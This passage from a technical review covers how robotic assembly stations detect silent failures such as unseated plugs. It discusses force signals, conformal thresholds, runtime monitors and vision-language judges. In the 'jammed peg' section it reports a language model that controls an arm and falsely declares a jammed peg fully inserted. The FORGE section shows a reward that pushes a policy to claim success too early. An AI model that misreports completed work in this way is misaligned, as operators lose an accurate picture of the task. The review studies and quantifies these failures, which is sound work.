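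eₜ = ‖F̂ₜ − Fₜ‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and measured values of three forces and three torques. The robot calculates the measured values from its joint torques, so it doesn't need a force sensor at the wrist. When the error exceeds a threshold, the robot pauses and a person demonstrates a correction.

Across five plug tasks, three of them on a real robot, 98.8% of the alarms were correct when the threshold was low enough to catch every failure. When alarms were based on the policy's own reconstruction error, which measures how well it copies movements, not force, 75.2% were correct. The difference was largest for a two-pin plug on the real robot, where the figures were 100% and 40%.

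Huang and colleagues chose each threshold using the failures, so an engineer who set thresholds from good runs alone could not expect the same results. Failures were also very common in some tasks. The policy failed in 96% of its real USB trials, so a detector that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time. The comparison is still encouraging for force signals, but it covers policies that failed far more often than would be acceptable in production.

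### Snap joints that start slightly out of place

The wrong target pose was the hardest plug fault to detect, but in an older experiment with snap joints, misplacement showed clearly in the measured force. In *Error Identification and Recovery in Robotic Snap Assembly*, Hayami, Wan and colleagues (2021) had a scripted robot push together two plastic parts with four snap joints. They shifted one part sideways by up to 2 mm and turned it by up to 2 degrees. They explain that camera images usually can't be used to predict failure from misalignments this small.

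The researchers wanted to detect errors before the parts snapped together badly, because snap joints are hard to take apart. They therefore used only about the first two seconds of each force and torque recording, before any error had occurred. They used functional principal component analysis to reduce each of the six curves to a few numbers that describe its shape. A decision tree then separated good runs from runs with one of eight combinations of shift and rotation, using the most useful force or torque at each branch. The force along the insertion direction distinguished good runs from bad ones, while signals in other directions helped identify the misalignment.

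In 85 validation runs, the tree identified the state correctly in 74 (87%) with 1.8 seconds of data, 84 (99%) with 1.9 seconds and 83 (98%) with 2.0 seconds. If its classification was uncertain, the robot backed off by a millimetre and pressed sideways in both directions to gather more evidence. This raised the number of correct identifications to 79 with 1.8 seconds of data and to all 85 with 2.0 seconds. The robot then moved the part opposite to the error and tried again.

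This test was easier than the Fraunhofer one. The tree trained on labelled failures of each type, the robot repeated the same motion, and the parts did not vary. The validation runs also left out borderline cases. Parts in the good runs were at most 0.5 mm and 0.5 degrees out of place, while those in the bad runs were out by at least 1.5 mm or 1.5 degrees. A part 1 mm out of place would be a better test for silent failures, because one clip might engage and another might not.

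### Which faults would have stopped the station

The Fraunhofer study did not include a station check, so it can't show which faults were silent. A simple check would probably have caught most of the plug faults. *GaP* (2026) describes a scripted routine for USB-C plugs that confirms an insertion only when the depth exceeds 6 mm at a force of 30 N. A stove connector would need different limits, but a similar check would reject a missing plug, which meets almost no resistance, and a misaligned plug that stands upright at the socket. It would also catch the different connector, which was too small to go in fully. A connector that fits completely but has the wrong seal would be a better example of a silent failure, but the researchers did not test one.

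*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a station where the robot pulls back and retries when a load cell detects a stuck cable.

A loose station check may be most likely to miss the wrong target pose, which was also the plug fault hardest for the autoencoder to detect. If someone has moved the workpiece, the arm may still reach its programmed end position. The average force range for this fault was also slightly smaller than normal, so the insertion could stay within limits on both travel and maximum force. Requiring a minimum force at full depth might catch the fault.

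The final-torque check described earlier should catch a missing screw, because the tool has nothing to tighten, so the low score for that fault matters less than it seems. A missing thread should usually fail the same check, while a blocked hole might need the angle window. The wrong sandpaper is harder to catch, because the polishing motion and force can both stay within limits while the surface finish is wrong. It also had the lowest AUROC of all the faults.

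A clearly incorrect assembly can also meet a force limit. In the scripted experiments in *Autonomous Industrial Assembly using Force, Torque, and RGB-D sensing*, Watson, Miller and Correll (2020) had a robot move a pulley in a spiral until the forces suggested that it had dropped onto its shaft. Seven of the 20 trials failed. In each failure, the pulley was tilted but still met the force condition, and it fell off when the gripper opened.

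### A missing rise in force

The Fraunhofer list omits the most relevant fault for a connector, a correctly aligned plug that stops just short of its seat. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a learned policy on a real arm. In a successful insertion, the force rises when the plug touches the socket, falls almost to zero as the plug slides in, and rises sharply when it seats. In the failure, the plug entered correctly but the policy stopped early, so the force did not rise a second time.

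This run would pass a limit on maximum force, because its force is lower than in a good run, but it would fail a check that requires the final rise. The recording doesn't show how often this failure happens. The standard policy completed 12 of 40 plug insertions, and the researchers' version, which makes more use of current and recent force, completed 23. Two other policies with force input completed 13 and 12, so giving a policy force readings doesn't guarantee that it will use them to finish the insertion.

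The final rise in force isn't conclusive either. *CoTacWAM* (2026) notes that seating a plug and pushing it against the socket panel can both produce strong resistance. Its detector therefore uses recent force and motion together to determine whether the plug was making progress before the force rose, and raises an alarm only if the evidence persists.

Another possibility is to detect the snap itself. In *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies*, Kumar, Barat S and colleagues (2025) recorded about 500 scripted insertions of parts such as USB-C plugs, pen caps and spectacle lenses. A clip bends as it goes in, then releases its energy in a brief jolt. The researchers trained the same type of network on each sensor's data to recognise that jolt.

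| Signal | F1 for detecting the snap |
|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 0.88 |
| Force along the insertion direction | 0.87 |
| Joint effort | 0.86 |
| Accelerometer | 0.81 |
| Contact microphone | 0.72 |
| Fingertip pressure | 0.69 |
| Sideways force | 0.62 |

Bedi's results didn't show whether sensor noise would obscure the evidence in joint velocities. Here, velocity worked about as well as force on a real arm. But these networks were given windows that a person had aligned with the snap, and they performed inconsistently on a live stream, where a window might contain only half of the snap. A second network that tracks how the signal changes over time reached an F1 of 0.98 on recorded data. It missed 10 of 450 windows with a snap and raised 10 false detections in 6,600 windows without one. These counts don't measure recall for unseated plugs, because they are for half-second windows and not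 finished joints.

If a station required a snap before passing a joint, the detector's errors would have different effects from an anomaly detector's. A missed snap would reject a good joint, while a friction jolt that resembled a snap could let an unseated plug through. Kumar and colleagues warn that joint velocity may be too weak a signal on robots with high friction or high gear ratios. A soft clip within tolerance could also produce a weaker jolt than the clips used in training. An engineer would therefore need to test the detector with the softest clips the drawing permits, including insertions that stop just before the clip engages.

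## Runtime monitors that read the policy itself

The Fraunhofer detector compared the robot's motion and force with recordings of good runs. A runtime monitor can also use the observations the policy receives and the actions it plans. The expected signs of trouble are observations unlike those in successful runs, or plans that are unusually uncertain or keep changing.

Two features of current policies make these monitors practical. The policy's image encoder reduces each camera image to a list of numbers, or embedding, which is easier to compare than raw pixels. Many policies also plan a short sequence of actions, or action chunk, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Successive chunks overlap, so a monitor can check whether the overlapping actions match.

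Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks such as pushing blocks, folding towels and closing boxes. None of the studies included a station check, and most of the failures were easy to see, so the results can't show how many silent failures a monitor would catch.

### A threshold with a false-alarm guarantee

A monitor calculates a score at every time step, and an engineer has to set a threshold for how high the score may go. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting this threshold from a sample of successful runs, called calibration runs.

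Suppose an engineer has 50 calibration runs and wants no more than 5% of good runs to raise an alarm. The engineer takes the highest score from each run and sorts the 50 values in ascending order. If a new good run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the 51 runs is equally likely, its highest score has the same chance of landing in any of the 51 places in the ranking. With the 49th smallest calibration score as the alarm threshold, the new run raises an alarm only if it lands in 50th or 51st place, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th smallest score would raise this to 3/51, or 5.9%, so the 49th is the lowest that meets the target.

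Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, give the general rule. With M calibration runs and a false-alarm target δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49. With only ten runs, the rule asks for the 11th smallest of ten scores, which doesn't exist. Even the highest of the ten guarantees only 1/11, or 9.1%. A 5% target needs at least 19 calibration runs, and a 1% target needs 99.

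If a new good run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that it raises an alarm at any point is guaranteed to be at most δ. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set can be higher than δ. If the threshold is the 49th-lowest of 50 calibration scores, there is about a 28% chance that its actual false-alarm rate is above 5%.

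Recall has no such guarantee, because the calculation uses no failed runs. A monitor that scored runs at random would also meet the false-alarm target but catch about 4% of failures.

Someone also has to establish the true outcome of every calibration run, rather than rely on the station check. Silent failures can pass that check, so some of the runs it labels successful may be unseated plugs, and their scores will help set the threshold.

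### Unfamiliar observations

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores and found that one of their own, logpZO, performed most consistently. It uses flow matching, a technique that trains a network to turn data into random noise. During training, the software mixes an observation O with noise Z,

O[s] = O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1

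and the network f learns to predict the difference Z − O from the mixture. To score a new observation, the monitor takes a single step towards the noise and measures where it ends up:

Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖Ẑ‖²

If training pairs observations with noise at random, as is usual, the score seems to measure how accurately the network cancels the observation. This is a simpler explanation than that of Xu and colleagues, who expect a familiar observation to end up among typical noise values and an unfamiliar one to land further out. At s = 0 the network receives only the observation, and the noise averages zero, so the best prediction is −O. For a familiar observation of 2, the network outputs about −2 and the score is close to zero. For an unfamiliar observation of 6, it might output −3.5, which leaves 2.5 and a score of 6.25. The score therefore behaves much like the reconstruction error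 in the Fraunhofer detector, and could fail in the same way if the network happens to cancel an unfamiliar observation accurately.

A score that normally rises when the gripper touches a part needs a threshold that rises too. Xu and colleagues divide the successful runs into two groups and use one of them to calculate the average score μₜ at each time. For each run in the other group, they find the largest deviation from this average, relative to a scale s(t) that can follow the normal variation. The conformal method then selects a value h from these deviations, and the threshold at time t is

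ηₜ = μₜ + h s(t)

Each run still contributes a single number, so the false-alarm guarantee covers the whole run.

The simulated tasks included two precision tasks, placing a square nut on a rod and assembling a frame from several parts. For each task, the researchers trained the scoring network on the policy's own demonstrations, calibrated the threshold on 747 to 989 successful runs, and tested one type of policy on 1,000 normal runs. They also tested it on 2,000 runs in which they moved the camera up 10 cm partway through to simulate a bump, but they never varied the parts.

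logpZO ranked among the top three scores in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons. An earlier action-consistency score did so in nine, and a method that measures the distance to clusters of familiar embeddings did so in three. With the best of the researchers' candidate scores chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate) was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. An engineer who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

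Some nuts ended up slightly tilted on the rod, which resembles an unseated plug more closely than a dropped part does. The published results don't report recall separately for that failure. Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple robot readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score would probably miss a plug that stopped slightly short while the gripper opened and closed as usual.

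### Plans that keep changing

The action-consistency score in that comparison is STAC, which Agia describes in the thesis. At each planning step, the monitor samples a batch of action chunks from the policy and compares it with the previous batch over the period that both cover.

A policy may have several good ways to do a task, such as passing a cable on the left or the right, so two random samples can differ without anything being wrong. STAC therefore compares the whole batches. One suitable measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

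MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are chunks from the old batch, b and b′ are chunks from the new one, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical chunks and approaches 0 for very different ones. For a simplified example, suppose k is 1 for two chunks on the same side of the cable and 0 otherwise. If both batches are split evenly between left and right, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If every old chunk goes left and every new chunk goes right, the result is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

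STAC adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold calibrated on the totals from successful runs. Agia used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for a real one. In a simulation where the robot pushed a T-shaped object of varying size and proportions, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. In another simulation, two robots closed boxes, including some with unfamiliar dimensions. STAC classified 96% of all test runs correctly, but scores based on the policy's training loss and reconstruction error reached 94% and 95%.

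Adding up the distances creates a problem for detecting silent failures. The total can never decrease, so a long run may cross the threshold even if its plans are as consistent as usual. When Xu and colleagues ran STAC on the square-nut task, its alarms came after 352 time steps on average, whereas a successful run took 151. Römer and colleagues conclude that a running total recognises failures mainly because they last longer. When they tested STAC on Agia's recordings of the T-shaped object using only recent time steps, its balanced accuracy was 71% and its recall was 49%. A run that leaves a plug unseated but passes the station check usually finishes on time, so it would not raise the total by lasting longer.

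A simpler consistency score avoids the running total. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, compare each new chunk with the combined plan from earlier steps:

TIDE = (1/n) Σ (old value − new value)²

The sum runs over the n values that both plans predict. If the old plan was to push a plug to 19.0, 19.5 and 20.0 mm and the new one is to push it to 19.0, 19.2 and 19.4 mm, TIDE is (0 + 0.09 + 0.36)/3 = 0.15. The calculation needs only one chunk per step, so it also works for policies that always produce the same plan from the same observation. In Xu and colleagues' tests, STAC used 256 samples per step and took 1.45 seconds to calculate them.

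Zheng and colleagues tested TIDE on six tasks with a real two-armed robot, such as putting a wrench in a box and folding a towel. They calibrated it on ten successful runs per task, and the published rates imply about 20 test runs per task.

| Monitor | Average recall | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE | 92% | 2% |
| Xu and colleagues' method, with a different score from logpZO | 91% | 34% |
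| Novelty score from Römer and colleagues | 91% | 41% |

TIDE did worst on the towel, where it missed half the failures. None of the tasks involved precise insertion or altered parts.

The 2% false-alarm rate was measured in testing. It isn't a conformal guarantee for whole runs, because the researchers calibrated the threshold on individual time steps, allowing 0.1% of steps in successful runs to exceed it. At 30 steps per second, a 20-second run has 600 steps, so a successful run would have an average of 0.6 steps above the threshold. Those steps could be concentrated in a few runs or spread over many. Raising the allowance to 5% reduced TIDE's balanced accuracy from 95% to 51%, so the 0.1% setting suits TIDE but may not have been the fairest one for the other methods.

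After an alarm, *Rewind-IL* moves the arm back to an earlier checkpoint and lets the policy try again. This raised average success from 67% to 80%, and from 18% to 77% when a person deliberately disturbed the task. At a connector station, a retry could correct a misaligned plug, but only if the monitor raises an alarm.

### Requiring two warnings at once

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, scores how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain its plans are. It raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds.

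The observation score uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on embeddings from successful runs. The score is the difference between their outputs, which should be small for familiar embeddings and larger for new ones.

For the action score, the monitor samples a batch of chunks and divides the space of possible gripper positions into cells. For each future time step, it calculates the entropy

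H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of samples in a cell, and adds the values over the chunk. If all the samples fall in one cell, the entropy is 0. An even split between two cells gives 1, and an even split between eight gives 3. A policy with two clear routes therefore has low entropy even if the routes are far apart, whereas a measure of variance would treat it as highly uncertain. FIPER adds each score over a window of recent planning steps, so a brief spike is less likely to cause an alarm.

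The combined alarm also has a conformal guarantee. It can't occur without an action warning, so if at most 5% of good runs produce an action warning, at most 5% produce a combined alarm. But FIPER's main results use a more sensitive threshold that treats each time step separately, which the guarantee doesn't cover. FIPER also uses the same successful runs to train the observation score and calibrate the thresholds, whereas the proof requires separate runs.

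Three of the five test tasks used objects with changed dimensions. The last column gives the best balanced accuracy among four existing methods.

| Task | What changed | Test runs | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | Block dimensions, box positions | 400 | 75% | 43% | 66% | 67% |
| Stacking blocks | Block sizes, target position | 800 | 84% | 38% | 73% | 75% |
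| Pushing a T-shaped object | Shape and dimensions | 300 | 98% | 56% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope | Starting position, twist | 20 | 100% | 30% | 85% | 67% |
| Pushing a chair | Starting position | 20 | 100% | 7% | 96% | 92% |

FIPER has the best average, but its lead over the best existing method comes entirely from the rope and chair tasks, with 20 runs each. In each of the three tasks with changed dimensions, another method matched or slightly beat it, but FIPER was more consistent because no other method did well in all three. These tests provide little evidence about tolerances, since the robot pushed or stacked the objects without fitting them into anything, and the target was also moved in two of the three tasks.

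FIPER's average false-alarm rate of 35% would stop 3,500 of every 10,000 good assemblies. The time-varying conformal threshold cut the rate to 16%, but it also lowered recall from 91% to 72% and delayed the alarms. A late alarm matters less for a silent failure than for a collision, if the product is still at the station. But Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may be too low for an assembly line.

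### Good joints that raise alarms

A conformal threshold controls false alarms only while new runs remain exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a new batch of parts can break that condition. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 8 and a rougher batch of plastic adds 2 to every score without affecting the joints. Any run that would previously have scored above 6 now raises an alarm. If 15 of the 50 calibration runs scored above 6, the false-alarm rate rises to roughly 30%.

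In Agia's box experiment, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs with unfamiliar box dimensions. A monitor that compared the policy's embeddings with those from successful runs caught every failure, but it also flagged every success. STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged only 7% of the successes. This is good evidence that a policy's plans can stay consistent when it handles an unfamiliar part correctly, at least in a task with much looser tolerances than connector assembly.

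FIPER's combined alarm has a similar purpose. With the sensitive threshold, raising an alarm when either score crossed its threshold flagged 95% of successful runs. Requiring both scores to cross reduced this to 35%, but also lowered recall from 100% to 91%.

Xu and colleagues tried recalibrating instead. On real robots, thresholds set under normal conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour. Recalibrating with successful runs from the changed conditions helped, but in the towel tests only 13 or 14 of these runs set the width of the threshold band, too few for a 5% guarantee. The researchers also suggest that some of the flagged runs were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. At an assembly station, a slow insertion that fully seats the plug is still good, so only inspecting the joint could show whether a flagged run had failed.

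A factory that recalibrated for each batch would need at least 19 inspected good assemblies per batch to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate, and 99 for 1%. Calibrating once on a mixture of batches requires fewer inspections, but the guarantee covers only the mixture. If 4% of plugs come from a rough batch, the monitor could flag every one of them and still meet a 5% target.

### Bad joints that raise none

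The opposite error occurs when a policy makes a consistent plan that is wrong for the part. Suppose a policy has learned to push a plug 20.0 mm, and a new socket needs 20.5 mm but looks the same to the camera. If the arm's readings are also normal, the observations are familiar. The sampled plans all end at 20.0 mm, so their entropy is low, and each new plan matches the last. logpZO, FIPER, STAC and TIDE would all give this run an ordinary score.

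A monitor that reads the planned actions as well as the observations is subject to the same limit on detection, because the policy computes those actions from the observations and random numbers that are independent of the socket. Adding the actions therefore doesn't increase the total variation distance between good and bad joints, which sets the limit.

Embeddings can make part variation harder to detect because the policy's encoder filters out details irrelevant to the task. Römer and colleagues consider this filtering an advantage. But if every socket in training had the same depth, training did not require the encoder to preserve signs of a different depth, even if they were visible in the image.

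FIPER's way of reducing false alarms also makes this error more likely, because no matter how unfamiliar a part looks, the monitor raises no alarm unless the policy's plans are uncertain. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that TIDE has a related weakness, since biases in the policy can suppress the disagreement it measures. They suggest combining it with other signals.

In Agia's simulations, where most failures involved consistent plans, STAC alone caught 44% of the failures. Agia then added a progress monitor, which uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either monitor does. It caught 93% of the failures, and false alarms rose by only 7%.

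On the real chair-pushing task, STAC caught eight of ten failures, the progress monitor caught nine, and Sentinel caught all ten and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few failures, Sentinel's true recall could be as low as 74%. The progress monitor used GPT-4o in some of these tests, including the chair task, and replies took 14 seconds on average. Newer models may be faster and more accurate.

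The progress check is a convincing way to catch a robot that stalls or wanders off, as happened in many of these failures. A plug that stops half a millimetre short is harder to detect, because the video shows steady progress and the run ends on time. The improvement from 44% to 93% therefore can't be assumed to apply to connectors.

Agia notes that a guarantee on detecting failures would require recordings of failures. With those, the ranking argument used for false alarms works in reverse. Given 19 confirmed silent failures, an engineer could take the peak score from each and set the threshold just below the lowest peak. The next silent failure would then have at most a 1 in 20 chance of going undetected, provided it was exchangeable with those 19. The false-alarm rate would depend on how well the score separated good joints from bad ones. If 0.1% of assemblies failed silently, finding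 19 natural examples would mean inspecting about 19,000 assemblies. Staging the failures would be quicker, but staged failures may not be exchangeable with those in production.

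## Judging the finished assembly by sight and touch

A runtime monitor can miss a failure when the policy's plan is consistent but the result is bad. The alternative is to check the joint after the arm stops, using a camera, a touch sensor or a tug on the cable. In some recent experiments, a general vision-language model both controlled the robot and checked whether the work was done, and it sometimes signaled success too early.

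### A jammed peg reported as finished

In *TacZero*, Tanaka (2026) put one such model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in control of a robot arm and told it to push a peg to the bottom of a hole. Before each move, the model received an image from an overhead camera, the robot's state and the history of the trial. It replied with a target position for the gripper and a short note explaining the choice. It could also end the trial by reporting that the task was complete.

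In two of the three main conditions, the model also received readings from a touch sensor on one gripper finger. The sensor has 16 measuring points that each respond in three directions, and the software summed their readings in each direction. The model received these three totals either as numbers or as arrows drawn on the image. Regardless of what the model reported, an experimenter judged by eye whether the lower end of the peg was near the bottom of the hole.

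| Condition | Successes | Never entered | Jammed | Slipped in the grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, no touch | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Cylinder, touch as numbers | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cylinder, touch as arrows | 11 of 20 (55%) | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Rectangular peg, touch as numbers | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cylinder, touch as numbers, Claude Fable 5.1 in control | 2 of 10 (20%) | 7 | 0 | 1 |

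The numbers seemed to help with the cylinder, but with 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The arrows made little difference, perhaps because drawing them on a flat image loses some information about direction and size.

In both touch conditions, the model sometimes ended the trial after writing that the peg had reached the bottom, although the experimenter judged that it had jammed on the way down. Tanaka doesn't say how often this happened. Judging by the number of jams, it happened at most three times with the numbers and six times with the arrows.

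The model's notes suggest how this could happen. In one successful trial, it reported completion because the peg had almost stopped moving and the vertical touch reading had risen. A peg that jams halfway down produces the same two signs, but differs in the depth at which it stops and the sideways load from the wall of the hole. The model had no dimensions for the peg or the hole, only one camera view, and no picture of a finished insertion for comparison. Its notes rarely mentioned the sideways readings, even in trials that ended in a jam.

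Adding up the readings from the 16 measuring points may also have hidden some evidence. If a tilting peg produces readings of +10 counts at eight points and -10 at the other eight, the total is zero, the same as with no load.

These trials show that completion reports can be false, but they don't show what a policy learns from nominal parts, because the model had no training on peg insertion. The trials also had no station check. The jams would be silent failures only if a factory used the model's report as its check, and a simple depth limit would reject a peg stuck halfway.

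In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model three camera views, wrist forces and touch readings from both fingers, with written instructions for interpreting them. They told the model to check whether contact had occurred, whether it was in the intended place and whether it was proceeding as expected. For example, sideways force in a direction where the part should move freely can indicate a jam. The robot fully inserted connectors in 136 of 150 trials (90.7%) across 15 types, but Micro USB and Mini DisplayPort succeeded in only seven of ten trials each. The robots and parts differed from Tanaka's, so we can't tell from the two success rates how much the instructions helped.

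Shan and colleagues count an insertion as successful only if the connector reaches its mechanical limit in the socket, and specify that looking seated on camera is not enough. This is stricter than Tanaka's visual judgement, but it still tests only depth. An Ethernet plug with a broken clip can reach the end of its socket and pass the test, even though nothing holds it in place.

### A separate judge that looks at images

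A factory could instead leave the decision to a model that plays no part in controlling the robot. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained such a judge and released it openly. Its input is a written description of the task, ten images spaced evenly through the attempt, and the last image from any additional cameras. The model produces a score z₁ for the answer "true" and z₀ for "false", and the software converts them into a probability of success:

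p = e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₀/T) + e^(z₁/T))

This leaves out two negligible corrections. The constant T adjusts how confident the probabilities are, and Chen set it to 0.9 using validation data. If "true" scores 2 points higher than "false", the probability of success is about 90%. In the tests, the threshold between success and failure was 50%.

Chen fine-tuned an existing vision-language model on 52,598 recorded attempts from many real and simulated robots. The training changed only the language part of the model, not the image encoder.

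Other AI models labeled 10,216 of the recordings, about a fifth. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had to give the same answer with high confidence from four images, and Claude Opus 5.5 could veto the label if its answer was available. Chen warns that this filter may not remove errors the models share. If they all mistake a half-seated plug for a seated one, they will agree on the wrong label.

The table gives balanced accuracy. GPT-6 Astra received only four images per attempt, so its results are not a like-for-like comparison.

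| Test recordings | Attempts | RoboJev | Same model before robot training | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot type used in training | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Two tasks left out of training (part of the 268) | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Laboratories and robot set-ups not used in training | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 77.8% |

RoboJev's two error rates, the share of failures it missed and the share of successes it flagged, averaged 4.8% on the familiar robot and 21.8% in the unfamiliar settings, where the extra training gave no advantage. Suppose both rates are 21.8% at a factory where 100 of 10,000 assemblies are bad. RoboJev would catch 78 of the bad ones and flag about 2,160 good ones. It often underestimated the probability of success in the unfamiliar settings, so lowering the probability required to pass an assembly, using labelled attempts from the factory to choose the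 threshold, might reduce the false alarms, but it would also let more failures through.

Chen also tested the judge on public videos that one person had labelled. It was right on 126 of 135, but this excludes another 65 videos, almost a third of the total, whose outcome the person found unclear. The person would probably label an unseated plug that looks seated as a success rather than as unclear.

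None of the reported tests measures whether RoboJev can tell if a part is seated to within a millimetre. RoboJev correctly judged 74 of 80 attempts at the two tasks left out of its training, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a wooden peg. But a ring that misses its peg is much easier to see than a clip that stops half a millimetre short.

The software prepares images at about 288 pixels on the shorter side. If that side covers 400 mm of the workbench, one pixel covers 1.4 mm, and a half-millimetre gap takes up about a third of a pixel. For the gap to span three pixels, the camera would need to be close enough that the shorter side covers only 48 mm. Ten images of a 20-second attempt are about 2.2 seconds apart, so the snap of a clip will usually fall between two of them. Chen acknowledges that the judge can't certify an outcome the video doesn't show and may miss brief events.

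### The right hole and a firm fit

Even perfect touch sensing can't establish that a plug is in the correct socket. If two identical sockets sit side by side, a plug pushed into the wrong one meets the usual resistance, snaps into place and withstands a tug. A camera can show which socket the plug is in, but the image may look correct even when the plug is only half inserted.

In *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, Wu, Si and colleagues (2026) used one verifier for vision and another for touch. Their robot had to put a peg into the top-left or top-right hole of a fixture, with a clearance of about 1 mm. A learned policy proposed ten action sequences. A world model, a network trained to predict future sensor readings, then predicted the camera images and touch readings that would follow from each sequence. The visual verifier chose the sequence whose predicted image best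 matched the instruction. The tactile verifier then compared the predicted touch readings with the text "insert the peg", and the software adjusted the next eight steps to improve the match.

The researchers counted a visual success if the robot moved towards the correct side, and a contact success if the peg went into any hole. An attempt succeeded overall only if it met both conditions.

| | Peg in a hole | Peg not in a hole |
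|---|---|---|
| **Correct side** | Overall success | Visual success only |
| **Wrong side** | Contact success only | Neither |

Steering with both verifiers raised overall success from 8 to 16 of 20 trials. Steering by vision alone could bring the peg to the correct hole but leave it too misaligned to go in, while steering by touch alone could bring it to the wrong hole.

Adding the two scores worked less well than using them in sequence, because a high score for one can make up for a low score for the other. For example, a plan that scores 0.95 for position and 0.20 for contact has a total of 1.15, which is higher than the 1.10 of a plan that scores 0.55 for both. A station that judges finished joints should therefore set a separate limit for each score and reject a joint that fails either. This causes more false alarms. If each test rejects 2% of good joints, the two together reject up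 to 4%.

The verifiers in this study guided the robot before it moved and did not inspect the finished insertion. They would also be too inaccurate to do so. When Wu and colleagues compared pairs of recorded insertion attempts, each verifier ranked the better attempt higher in only 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings this weak can still help steer the robot because it can keep correcting its motion, but a final check is made only once.

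The researchers think the visual verifier had trouble distinguishing left from right. It was based on Robometer, the reward model that could barely distinguish the correct drawer from the wrong one in experiments by Luo and colleagues.

### A policy that estimates its own success

The cheapest judge is the policy itself, since it already processes the sensor readings. In an earlier example, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained policies by reinforcement learning to insert pegs, mesh gears and thread nuts. Along with each movement, the policy outputs a number a between 0 and 1 to indicate whether the task has succeeded. Training took place in simulation, where the true outcome y is known (1 for success and 0 for failure), and the reward included the term

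R = −|a − y|

On the real arm, the robot stopped once a exceeded 0.9.

A value of 0.9 doesn't mean 90% confidence, because this reward favours extreme answers. If the probability that the task has succeeded is q, the expected reward is

−[q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a]

The expected reward is linear in a, so the best output is 1 when q is above one half and 0 when it is below. With q = 0.6, an output of 1 gives an average reward of −0.40, and an output of 0.6 gives −0.48. This reward encourages the policy to declare success as soon as success is more likely than not, which is far too early for a factory. Penalising the squared error instead would make q the best output.

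The researchers measured how often the policy was right when it stopped early because it had predicted success. Each result comes from 45 trials on the real arm.

| Task | Correct completion calls, with force input | Correct completion calls, without force input |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm peg | 100% | 59% |
| Gear | 95% | 60% |
| M16 nut | 50% | 100% |

Without force readings, 41% of the policy's calls that the peg task was complete were false. Noseworthy and colleagues explain that force helps the policy sense when the peg has reached the bottom of the socket or the gear has fully meshed. Force readings can be misleading, as Tanaka's jams show, but these policies had practised the task thousands of times in simulation, where the true outcome was available.

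For the nut, force input made judgments of completion worse, and overall success was also lower with force (44%) than without it (69%). The researchers suspect that the nut policy relied more heavily on force in simulation, so any difference between simulated and real forces affected it more. The nut's position is also weak evidence of threading, because a threaded nut and a loose one differ in height by only a fraction of a millimetre. The paper defines a threaded nut as one that a vertical motion can't lift off, so a robot could test this directly by pulling upwards.

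### What each kind of evidence can settle

For a connector, each kind of evidence covers only part of the specification.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Type of part, correct socket, visible gap | Clip inside the housing, gap behind the gripper |
| Touch and force | Contact, blocked movement, slip in the grip | Which socket the plug is in, why it stopped |
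| Sound | Whether something snapped | Which clip snapped, whether the plug stayed in |
| Electrical test | Whether the contacts touch | Whether the clip will hold |
| Pull test | Whether the joint withstands the load | Whether it is the right part |

In Bedi's simulation, a final image revealed 94% of the unseated pegs, while joint data revealed only 65%. On a real connector, a camera's usefulness depends on its angle, because one looking straight along the insertion direction can barely register depth. *Overview of Computer Vision Techniques in Robotized Wire Harness Assembly* (2023) describes a system that detected grasp and insertion faults by measuring how far the connector had shifted or turned relative to the gripper. Later researchers added a second camera at right angles to the first. *A Systematic Literature Review of Computer Vision Applications in Robotized Wire Harness* (2023)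 also describes checking the result with a camera after insertion.

Measuring the gap is useful only if the limit is tight enough. *OmniTact* (2020), a study of a touch sensor, counted an electrical plug as inserted if its prongs were in the outlet and the remaining gap was less than 2 mm, so a plug that stopped 1.5 mm short would pass.

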